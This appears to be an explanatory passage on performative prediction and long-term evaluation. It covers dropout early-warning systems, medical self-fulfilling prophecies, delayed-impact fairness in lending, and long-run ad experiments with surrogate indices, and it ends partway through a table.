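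DEWS ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen graduate had a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate, was 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The scores were too pessimistic, especially for White pupils. Even pessimism wouldn't matter to a school that only wants to know whom to help first, but uneven pessimism changes the order. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.6, so a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached the White pupils sooner.

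A good ranking doesn't show that the warnings helped anyone. To estimate whether they did, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, the method described earlier for risk grades, which compares people on either side of a boundary. DEWS labelled pupils high-risk if their score plus a margin, usually about 0.03, was below 0.785. Among the 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of that threshold, being labelled high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the threshold between low and moderate risk, the moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

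A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no gain, so the jump in graduation at Wisconsin's cutoff, Farina and Perdomo's example of an abrupt reaction, is not well established. Narrowing the interval to two points on either side would take roughly 22,000 pupils that close to the cutoff.

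The comparison also measures only a label's effect near a cutoff. It can't show how DEWS affected pupils far below the cutoff, whether having the scores changed how schools treated all pupils, or what help the label led to. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did.

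Researchers have also run a randomised trial of an early warning system in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly but the share of pupils with low grade averages had not. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports a drop in course failures in the same trial. A year was too short to measure graduation.

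Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one predictor on all the features and another only on features of the school and district, such as average maths scores and local income. They used each predictor to select the 11% of about 40,000 test pupils it rated most at risk, the same share that DEWS labelled high-risk. Among the pupils selected, 61% of those chosen with the individual predictor graduated, compared with 68% of those chosen with the school-level one. If help raises every selected pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, both choices raise the statewide graduation rate by 0.55 percentage points, so the individual predictor's extra accuracy makes no difference.

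This argument assumes that help works equally well in both groups, which nobody has measured. The school-level predictor also misses struggling pupils in good schools. But it can guide remedies that no individual score can target, such as smaller classes, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the approach offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The approach works because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income, and the study warns against applying the result to places like New York City.

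### A model that harms patients and looks better for it

In Wisconsin, the model had a good AUC but its benefit was uncertain. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a medical model's AUC can improve because the model is doing harm. The paper's example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer, and the numbers used here are invented. A hospital has always treated all these patients and now wants to spare some of them the side effects. It trains a model on its records to predict six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and decides to treat only patients with a good forecast. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

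| Tumour | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated | Model's forecast | New policy | Survival under new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% | 70% | Treat | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% | 50% | Don't treat | 30% |

With 100 patients of each kind, 120 survived under the old policy and only 100 survive under the new one. Yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the patients with the worse forecast now do worse than before. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have kept survival at 120 and the AUC at 0.60, with half as much radiotherapy.

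Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse the case where a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one adopts a policy based on a single yes-or-no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes. The AUC rises if the gap in outcomes between the groups widens, either because the group with the better prognosis improves or because the other group gets worse. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, they found harmful models whose AUC rose, in some cases by more than 0.1. They also describe how a hospital may withdraw a model that was saving lives, because giving an effective heart drug to high-risk patients narrows the gap and lowers the AUC.

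Hospitals can also check calibration. A forecast of 70% is calibrated if 70% of the patients who receive it survive. This check would catch the radiotherapy problem, because the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance and only 30% survive. But a model that passes the check both before and after deployment may not be worth having. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model passes both times only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or the change made no difference to the outcome. Each group then survives at the same rate as before, so using the model has neither saved nor harmed anyone.

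They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This is slightly too strong when the treatment is a burden. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would leave every survival rate unchanged and every forecast correct, but spare 100 patients the side effects. With more features, the check could also miss real effects, because gains and losses among patients with the same forecast might cancel out.

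### Making people easier to predict

Minimising performative risk takes people's reactions into account, but it can still be the wrong goal. The best forecast for the biased coin overstated the true rate because this made the tosses more predictable. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work out how far the effect can go. If an outcome occurs with probability q and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is

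(f − q)² + q(1 − q).

This is the forecast error plus the uncertainty of the outcome, which steering reduces by pushing q towards 0 or 1. Tsoy and colleagues assume a linear reaction,

q − ½ = α(f − ½) + (1 − |α|)(s − ½),

where s is the rate that would occur without any forecast, and α sets the strength and direction of the reaction.

Suppose a drug cures 70% of patients, and a placebo effect gives α = 0.2. An accurate forecast of 70% leaves the cure rate at 70%, with a loss of 0.210. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is 76.7%, which raises the cure rate to 71.3% and lowers the loss to 0.207. But this forecast overstates the drug's effect by five points, which makes it harder to find the best drug. When α reaches 0.375, the optimal forecast for this drug is 100%. For a drug that cures 30% of patients, the same formula with α = 0.2 gives a forecast of 23.3%, which lowers the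 cure rate to 28.7%. This happens because squared error is as low for a predictable failure as for a predictable cure.

Over an infinite horizon, the distortion grows if changes in the cure rate carry over to later periods. Suppose that, without a forecast, the rate would move halfway back to 70% each period, and that each period's loss counts 0.9 times as much as the previous period's. The optimal forecast then settles at 87.6% and the cure rate at 75.9%. If the developer ignored the reaction and kept forecasting the latest rate, both would stay at 70%.

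When people act against the forecast, the performatively optimal forecast can instead shift the outcome less than an ordinary one. Suppose road A would be quieter than road B on 70% of days, and α = −0.2 because drivers crowd onto the road that the forecast favours. Over one period, an ordinary forecast of 70% lowers the share of days when road A is quieter to 62%, while the performatively optimal forecast of 61.4% lowers it only to 63.7%. But if drivers react strongly and the provider updates its forecasts faster than they can adapt, the optimal forecasts can send traffic back and forth between the roads. All these results concern a single probability with a linear reaction, and they don't measure how strong the incentive is in any real system.

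Requiring calibration would rule out exaggerated forecasts but not bad outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that perfectly calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes and lead to a poor equilibrium. If a mentor's forecasts always became the trainees' true chances of success, telling everyone that they had a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated, and so would telling everyone 100%, but half of the trainees would fail in the first case and none in the second.

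### Training for the decision

Look-ahead regularisation keeps accuracy as a goal but penalises a model that would mislead people who act on it. Rosenfeld, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, consider a public calculator for heart-attack risk. If its model links wine with lower risk, users may decide to drink more wine. Two models can be about equally accurate and still encourage very different behaviour, which gives the developer room to choose. Unlike in outcome performativity, people here change their features. Training repeats these steps:

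1. Assume that each user changes the features they control by a fixed-size step in the direction that most improves their prediction.
2. Estimate a lower limit L that the user's new outcome will exceed with a chosen level of confidence. The model that estimates L gives more weight to people in the data who resemble users after such a change.
3. Fit the predictor by minimising Σ(ŷ − y)² + λ Σ max(0, y − L), where y is the present outcome, higher values are better, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

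The penalty is zero when the user can be confident of ending up no worse off. In a test on wine quality where only some properties could change, the share of wines that improved rose from 40% to 100%, with little or no loss of accuracy. Rosenfeld and colleagues calculated these improvements with a more flexible model fitted to the whole dataset, not by making new wine.

The method assumes that the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same after people change their behaviour. If wine drinkers have healthier hearts because they are richer, that assumption fails, and the method may still recommend wine. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that the method could then make outcomes worse, and that the assumption can't be tested with observational data. The estimates can also fail when users change so much that the data contain few people like them.

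A developer can instead train a model to predict the treatment effect,

E[outcome with treatment − outcome without treatment | x].

The effect is 20 points for fast-growing tumours and zero for slow-growing ones, so the model would select the right patients for radiotherapy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this approach, or a model that predicts the outcome under each treatment. But the hospital has treated everyone, so it has no records of what happens without radiotherapy. Even a hospital that treated only some patients would have to know every factor that influenced both its doctors' choices and survival to estimate the effect from its records. A randomised trial avoids this problem but needs many patients. With 100 treated and 100 untreated patients with fast-growing tumours, the standard error of the 20-point effect would be nearly seven points, and larger in any subgroup.

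### Testing the deployment

A good estimate of the treatment effect doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore think the best test is a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This measures the effect of the whole deployment, which depends on whether staff read the scores and have any help to offer.

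*Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) explains what such a trial should randomise. If a system advises on one patient at a time, researchers can randomise patients. If everyone in a school can see the scores, or the system allocates a limited service, they should randomise whole schools. Randomising schools makes the trial less precise, because pupils in the same school tend to have similar outcomes. If 5% of the variation in outcomes lies between schools, a trial with 40 schools of 100 pupils each is about as informative as one with 670 unrelated pupils. An organisation with only one site can't randomise sites, and the alternatives require further assumptions.

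Organisations that can't randomise often compare outcomes before and after launch, which can be misleading. Suppose a district's graduation rate was 84%, 85% and 86% in the three years before launch and 86.5% in the year after. The new rate is 1.5 points above the earlier average of 85%, so the system seems to have helped. But if the upward trend had continued without the system, the rate would have reached 87%, so the system may have lowered it by half a point. Wilder and Zhou recommend comparing the result with a projection of the earlier trend or, better, with similar organisations that did not use the system.

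Even a well-designed trial of an eighth-grade warning can't measure its effect on graduation for at least four years. Wisconsin trained new models every year, so by then its schools would have been using the fifth version. Researchers could measure attendance or grades sooner, but Wilder and Zhou ask them for evidence that these measures track what matters to the people in the trial.

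## Can a lending rule that is fair today do harm later?

Lenders usually check for fairness by comparing how they treat different groups when they make a decision. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, call such measures static and warn that they may not produce fairness in the long run. A lending decision also has a delayed impact, or later effect, on applicants, and a rule that looks fair at the time can make this impact worse.

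### A loan that can help or hurt

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank that lends to a disadvantaged group A and a better-off group B. Each applicant has a credit score x, and ρ(x) is the chance that someone with that score repays. The bank gains u₊ from a repaid loan and u₋, a negative amount, from a default, so its expected profit on a loan is u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x)). The borrower's score changes too, by c₊ after repayment and c₋ after default. The expected change is

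Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

If π(x) is the share of a group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, the group's average score changes by

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x).

In the experiment, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan lends only if that chance is above 80%. A borrower with a 70% chance of repaying would therefore gain 7.5 points on average from a loan that the bank does not want to make.

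Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score as long as every loan that is profitable for the bank also helps the borrower on average. The proof wouldn't cover a lender that lost only as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, because that lender would approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, and some of those loans could hurt the borrower on average.

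### The outcome curve

The outcome curve plots Δμ against the share of a group that gets loans, with the highest scores approved first. It rises as long as the next borrower can expect to gain, and then falls. Suppose that in group A, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying, another 20% have a 70% chance and the other 60% have a 40% chance (the numbers are invented).

| Share of group A with loans | Average change in score | Position on the curve |
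|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | The bank's most profitable rate |
| 40% | +12.0 | Best rate for the group |
| 42.5% | +10.5 | Relative harm begins above this rate |
| 60% | 0 | Active harm begins above this rate |
| 70% | −6.0 | Active harm |

Relative harm means the group does worse than it would under a bank that only maximised profit. Active harm means the group's average score falls.

One common fairness criterion, demographic parity, requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Suppose that in group B, 70% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and 30% have a 40% chance. Without the requirement, the bank would lend to 20% of A and 70% of B. If A makes up only 10% of applicants, the cheapest way to equalise the rates is to keep all the good loans to B and lend to 70% of A as well, which includes many bad loans. A's average score then falls by 6 points.

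If A makes up 30% of applicants, bad loans cost the bank too much, so it lends to 40% of each group. This rate is best for A, but B's average gain drops from 36.75 points to 21. The same criterion can therefore give A its best outcome or cause it active harm, depending on A's share of applicants.

Another criterion, equal opportunity, requires that the same share of people who would repay get a loan in each group (equal true positive rates). In the example with a small group A, equal opportunity is even worse than demographic parity. The bank lends to 84% of B's repayers, and to reach 84% of A's it has to lend to about 78% of everyone in A, which lowers A's average by 10.6 points.

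Liu and colleagues found that each criterion can do harm in cases where the other helps. For example, equal opportunity is safer if the groups' score distributions have the same shape but A's is lower, and if lending to everyone in A who scores above the group's average would still help A. But equal opportunity can reduce lending to A. Suppose 30% of A are almost certain to repay and the rest are almost certain to default. The bank already lends to most of A's repayers. If that share is larger than in B, the bank may equalise the two shares by turning away some of A's repayers.

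### Credit scores from 2003

Liu and colleagues applied the model to a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which ran from 300 to 850. They compared black and white non-Hispanic borrowers, weighted as 18% and 82% of the population. A borrower counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months.

When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the expected average score of black borrowers. Equal true positive rates did not lower it and had nearly the same effect as profit maximisation. When the bank lost ten times as much, it required a 91% chance of repayment and lent so cautiously that neither criterion lowered that score.

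Liu and colleagues calculated these outcomes from real scores and repayment rates, but they assumed how the loans would change scores (a gain of 75 points or a loss of 150). The experiment shows that harm is possible with realistic score distributions, but not that any bank's fairness policy has caused it. These criteria also generally require a different cutoff for each group, which may face legal challenges.

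A bank's mistakes about group A can change whether a lending rule harms the group. Suppose the bank wrongly estimates that half of A's best borrowers have a 70% chance of repaying. To maximize profit, it then lends to 10% of A instead of 20%, and A's average gain falls from 10.5 points to 5.25. A rule that raised lending to 45% of A would give the group a gain of 9 points, which is an improvement on 5.25 but would be relative harm if the scores were accurate and A could have gained 10.5. Liu and colleagues prove that underestimating a group also lowers the share of it that the bank lends to under demographic parity, which makes overshooting less likely.

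### Refusals and later rounds

In the model, a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged on average. In reality, a refusal can lower it, though Liu and colleagues say the effect is small compared with that of a default. Refusals might matter more if the outcome were a person's wealth or career. In the example, if each refusal lowered the applicant's score by more than 33 points, lending to 70% of group A would harm the group less than lending at the bank's own rate of 20%.

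The model also covers only one round of lending and leaves out applicants who change their features to get a loan. Liu and colleagues chose one round because designers usually know when they will next review a system, and because over longer periods changes in the economy may matter more than the lending rule. But borrowers carry their new scores into the next round, so the population a lender faces then depends on earlier lending decisions.

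*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes simulations by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google that followed such a population over many rounds. The bank that enforced equal opportunity lent too much to the disadvantaged group, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than under a profit-maximising bank, as the one-step model predicts. But the group received many more loans in total. Whether the rule helped the group depends on whether well-being means a good credit score or access to credit.

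The simulations also showed that two groups can have equal true positive rates in every round but unequal rates overall. Suppose a bank lends to 50% of each group's repayers in one year and 80% in the next. If group 1 has 100 repayers in the first year and 300 in the second, 290 of its 400 repayers get loans, or 72.5%. If group 2 has 300 and then 100, 230 of its 400 do, or 57.5%. An auditor who checks each year separately would miss this difference, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox.

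Equality can also be temporary. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models two groups that, when they have equal advantages, drift apart by chance and come together again. A very small advantage in how one group's members support each other can keep the groups apart permanently. An institution that reaches demographic parity would still have to keep checking for it.

### Groups that leave

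In these lending simulations, people keep applying whatever happens to them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study a service that people can leave, such as a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with some accents. Each round, a share ν(R) of a group's users stays, which shrinks as their average loss R grows, and b new users join:

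next round's users = current users × ν(R) + b.

The developer then retrains the model on the current users. A group that loses users has less weight in the average loss, so the next model serves it worse and more of its users leave.

A fair rule can do harm later even if the groups start out equal. In one of the paper's examples, the best setting is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, the loss is the squared distance from the setting in use, and ν(R) = e^(−R). With groups of equal size, retraining picks 0 and both have a loss of 1. But if one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the setting moves towards the one that is best for that group. The larger group then keeps more of its users, and the difference in size grows by about 10% per round. Eventually the setting suits one group perfectly, and the other consists almost entirely of newcomers who soon leave.

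Hashimoto and colleagues prevent this with distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a set distance of the original. In practice, the developer chooses a cutoff η and minimises

E[max(0, ℓ − η)²].

This gives no weight to losses below η and extra weight to large ones. If η = 1, a loss of 1.5 contributes 0.25 and a loss of 3 contributes 4. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. In a simulated classification task, ordinary retraining usually began to fail the shrinking group after about 300 rounds, while the robust method kept its accuracy at around 80%.

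They also tested the method on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers retyped tweets in either African-American or Standard American English using an autocomplete system, and gave a thousand responses across ten versions of it. For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of workers who said they would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. The long-run user numbers come from a simulation based on these answers, because the experiment did not give workers the chance to leave over several rounds.

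Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, because the people with the highest losses may not be the group that has suffered discrimination. But refused applicants may still give up on a lender. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates applicants who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. A bank that looks only at its remaining applicants could then see a group's average score rise even though nobody in the group is better off.

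### Learning the delayed impact from records

A bank may not know how a loan affects its borrowers, and then it can't draw the outcome curve. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, replace the assumed effects with records of what happened after past decisions, such as each applicant's savings rate two years later. Their algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), works as follows:

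1. Split the records in two, and use one part to train a candidate model.
2. Use the other part to estimate the impact the candidate would have had. Each record gets a weight equal to the candidate's probability of making the recorded prediction, divided by the old model's probability of making it.
3. Calculate a confidence bound on each group's average impact. Return the candidate only if the bounds meet the required levels, and otherwise report "No Solution Found".

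Suppose the old model approved half of applicants of a certain kind and the candidate would approve 80%. Records of approvals get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and records of refusals get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If approved applicants later saved 10% of their income and refused applicants saved 5%, the weighted average savings rate is 9%, compared with 7.5% under the old model. As with the earlier prediction logs, this reweighting works only if the old model's decisions were partly random.

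The user sets a limit, say 10%, on the probability that ELF returns a model that breaks a given requirement. The guarantee assumes that a decision has the same effect whichever model makes it and that the world hasn't changed since the bank collected the records. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is hard to defend when the outcome takes years to observe. The second assumption also fails if a large number of new loans changes what a loan does for each borrower.

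ELF was tested on records of young people in foster care in the United States, with a classifier that predicts who will have a full-time job. The new model had to do at least as well as the old one for both black and white youth. ELF met this requirement every time it returned a model, while logistic regression and methods that enforce static fairness often or always failed it. With 1,000 records, ELF's accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for the other methods, though the difference shrank with more data. With 4,096 records, ELF returned a model in 91% of trials.

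The features came from real records, but Weber and colleagues invented the delayed impact. In the main experiment, they set it to 0.9 times the prediction (1 for a job, 0 for no job) plus a random part. On average, the requirement therefore meant little more than predicting a job for people of each race at least as often as before. The test confirms that the statistics work when the assumptions hold, but it did not measure how predictions affect young people in care.

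### Finding which assumptions matter

A developer without such records can instead test many guesses about the effects. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates a system repeatedly under different combinations of design choices and assumptions about the world, then fits a regression to find which of them most affect long-term fairness.

She and colleagues simulated 768 combinations of the bank's lending rule, its losses from defaults, and how much credit scores change after repayment or default. The choice between profit maximisation and equal opportunity explained about 77% of the variation in how far the gap in approval rates grew. The size of the penalty for default explained just over 1%. If that is right, a developer should spend more time choosing the lending rule than estimating the penalty. A sample of 135 combinations gave nearly the same ranking in 24 minutes instead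 of 2.3 hours.

Profit maximisation came out as the fairer rule in the simulations, but the measure favours it by counting only how much the gap in approval rates grows. The score is the largest later gap minus the gap at the start. A profit-maximising bank whose approval rates always differed by 50 percentage points would score zero, and so count as fairer than an equal-opportunity bank whose gap grew from 5 points to 15, which would score 10. The result therefore doesn't show which rule leaves the smaller gap. The researchers also did not check the simulations against real lending. They consider such a check very difficult and ethically questionable.

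### A static constraint or a direct objective

Liu and colleagues also propose dropping the fairness constraint and maximising the disadvantaged group's later well-being directly, while limiting how much profit the bank gives up:

maximise Δμ for group A, subject to a loss of profit below δ.

The bank then lends to the share of group A that is best for the group, or to the largest share the profit limit allows if that is smaller. In the example, the best share is 40%. Raising the share from 20% to 40% costs the bank, for each member of A, a tenth of the profit on a repaid loan. Demographic parity when group A is small costs seven times as much and lowers the group's average score. If the bank will give up only half the profit needed to reach 40%, it lends to 30% of A, and the group still gains 11.25 points.

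To enforce demographic parity, a bank only needs to know each applicant's group and how many applicants in each group get loans. Equal opportunity also requires knowing how many refused applicants would have repaid, which the bank never observes. In a lending simulation from *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), fairness-aware algorithms that learned only from approved applicants failed to correct unfairness in the whole population. Neither criterion uses information about how a loan affects the borrower, so the bank can't use either one to judge when more lending would do harm.

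Direct optimisation needs that information, and an error in it can do harm. Suppose a default lowers a borrower's score by 300 points instead of 150. A loan then helps only if the chance of repayment is above 80%. Lending to 40% of group A leaves its average score unchanged, whereas the bank's rate of 20% would have raised it by 7.5 points. The objective also ignores group B. With the original numbers, A gains 12 points at its best rate while B gains 36.75, so the gap between them widens.

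Adding a static constraint to a long-term objective doesn't reliably close that gap. In *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a simulated bank that did so didn't necessarily achieve long-term fairness. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) instead builds fairness into the reward for a simulated lender, whose decisions affect people's wealth and the pool of future applicants. Policies that accounted for the population's response did better on both efficiency and equity, and well-designed rewards based on social outcomes also improved both.

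Simulations like these depend on assumed effects because few datasets follow people after a decision. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) therefore had to add simulated changes to static records. A bank could measure the effect by randomly approving or refusing applicants with roughly a 60% to 80% chance of repaying, then comparing the two groups' later scores. If it defined default as the 2003 data do, it would have to wait 18 to 24 months for the results.

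## How can an outcome months away be measured in time to use it?

A lender that waits two years to see who defaults will probably have replaced its model before the result arrives. Online services have the same problem on a shorter timescale, because they care about how people behave over quarters or years but run most of their A/B tests for two weeks or less. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities discussed what to do about this.

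Participants said that when a social media platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect builds up exponentially, 28% of it has appeared by the end of a two-week test. The average over the two weeks is 15% of the final effect, so using that average as the estimate understates the final effect by a factor of nearly seven. The effect is delayed because people change their habits slowly. A reader who dislikes today's feed may still open the app tomorrow, and stop only after several bad days.

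### Separating habits from the immediate effect

A longer test gives habits time to change, but it doesn't show how much of the result is due to habit. Suppose people click on 5% of the ads on a search engine's ordinary results page. A page with more ads lowers this to 4% at once, because the extra ads are less relevant. Three months later, the rate on the fuller page is 3.8%. Users may have learned to ignore ads, or the season or another update may have changed how well the fuller page works. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe this problem at Google in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Habit effects there were often so small that minor changes in the immediate effect could hide them, and the team found it practically impossible to correct for those changes with a statistical model.

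They changed the experiment instead, by adding a post-period:

1. Assign users to two groups at random, and show both the ordinary page for a while to check that they behave alike.
2. Show one group the fuller page for several months, while the other keeps the ordinary page.
3. Show both groups the ordinary page again, and compare them.

In the last step everyone sees the same thing, so any difference must come from what the groups saw before. If the group that had seen more ads now clicks on 4.75% of ads and the other group on 5%, months of extra ads have made people 5% less likely to click.

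The post-period gives no result until the treatment has ended. To follow habits as they change, Google also shows the fuller page to a new random sample from a large pool of users each day, for that day only. These users nearly always see the ordinary page, so it shapes their habits. Each day, Google can compare that day's sample with the group that has had the fuller page all along. If the daily sample clicks on 4% of ads and the long-term group on 3.8%, the 5% relative difference is due to habit, because both groups saw the same page on the same day.

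Google tracked browser cookies instead of people, so the results might reflect a peculiarity of cookies that last for months. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely, because ad quality predicted how habits changed, and there is no obvious reason it would predict a bias in cookies.

### From a learning curve to the auction

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly the form

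U(t) = U∞(1 − e^(−kt)),

where U(t) is the change after time t, U∞ is the final change and k is the speed of learning. The same k fitted all ten changes reasonably well. An early reading can therefore predict the final effect. If half of the learning takes a month, a 2% fall after one month implies a fall of 4% in the end.

The team also wanted to predict U∞ without a long experiment. Each study took about three months and yielded one data point, so the team had very little data and chose simple, interpretable models. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main influence was the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. Users learned to ignore ads after seeing poor ones ("ads blindness") and to pay attention after seeing good ones ("ads sightedness").

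In 2011 Google added this long-term effect to the formula that ranks ads in its auction. Suppose ad A earns 5 cents on average each time it appears, but disappoints people and so costs 2 cents in later clicks, while ad B earns 4 cents and has no later effect. Ranking by immediate earnings puts A first, but subtracting the later loss leaves A with 3 cents, so B ranks first. Google could give the auction this long-term objective without reinforcement learning because it had estimated the later effects in separate experiments. Google also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

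### Other long experiments with ads

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service. For 21 months, Pandora kept them in nine groups that differed in how often ads interrupted the music and how many played each time. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. According to Quartz, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2% in the final month. A month-long test would have found a third of that, or roughly 0.7%. More ads also led more people to pay for the ad-free version. In a second Pandora experiment, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, subscriptions took less than six months to settle, but listening took over a year.

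Habits mattered less on LinkedIn. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) adapted Google's daily re-randomisation to vary the minimum gap between ads in the feed from three posts to nine, with six as the usual setting. About a million members had each gap permanently. About 50 million others had a 0.42% chance of seeing a new gap and otherwise saw the usual one. After three months, members who saw more ads had become less likely to click on them, but this change was much smaller than the immediate effect. The change was largest among less active members, who take longer to learn what the feed is like, and most of the long-term effects were still growing.

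Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, found that more prominent ads could even lead people to search more. In a two-month experiment on 3.3 million people, a search engine moved some ads from the centre of the page to the side for one group and left them in place for another. The group with central ads made 2.47% more searches, and the difference lasted after the experiment ended. This follow-up works like Google's post-period, so the lasting difference points to a change in habit. Sahni and Zhang suggest that ads help people find new websites that the ordinary results rank too low. The newest tenth of websites got 10% more traffic when ads were prominent.

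Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost entirely free of ads since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey that offered 53,166 users, some with ads and some without, money to give up Facebook for a month. The researchers carried out a random 2% of the choices. The median user wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads runs from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25. Users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, perhaps because ads led them to other sites. The survey covered only active users, so it would have missed anyone who had quit because of ads. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.

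The ads in these experiments differ in what they interrupt and how useful they are. An audio ad stops the music, while a reader can scroll past an ad in a feed, and someone using a search engine may be looking for what the ad offers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, argue that targeting matches ads to users better, which would make ads less of a burden. Sahni and Zhang's result is also consistent with Google's model, which predicts that good ads make people more willing to look at ads.

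The choice of outcome can also change the conclusion. Google measured willingness to click on ads, Pandora measured listening, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much people valued Facebook. Facebook users who saw ads spent a tenth less time on the service than those who didn't, but the two groups valued it about the same.

### Predicting the outcome from early signals

Few organisations can run every test for 21 months. A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a distant outcome, such as the size of a tumour in place of survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into one prediction using two sets of data. The first is a new experiment, which records who got the treatment, their background X and their early outcomes S, but not the distant outcome Y. The second is a set of older records with X, S and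 Y, which need not include the treatment. The surrogate index is the expected distant outcome given the other two,

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

estimated from the older records. If the experiment assigned the treatment at random, the estimated long-term effect is

average μ(S, X) with treatment − average μ(S, X) without treatment.

For this to equal the true effect, two assumptions have to hold:

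- **Surrogacy:** among people in the experiment with the same S and X, knowing who got the treatment tells nothing more about Y.
- **Comparability:** people with the same S and X have the same distribution of Y in the experiment as in the older records.

Suppose a streaming service wants to know how a new recommender affects the share of subscribers who stay for six months. In its records, each extra day of use in the first two weeks is associated with a chance of staying that is 2 percentage points higher, and each extra programme finished with one that is 3 points higher. In a two-week test, the new recommender adds 0.5 days of use and 0.2 finished programmes per person. The index predicts that the share who stay will rise by 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 percentage points.

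Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had assigned people at random and followed them for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The researchers tried to predict this figure using only Riverside's early results and the records of 13,725 people at three other sites.

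| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
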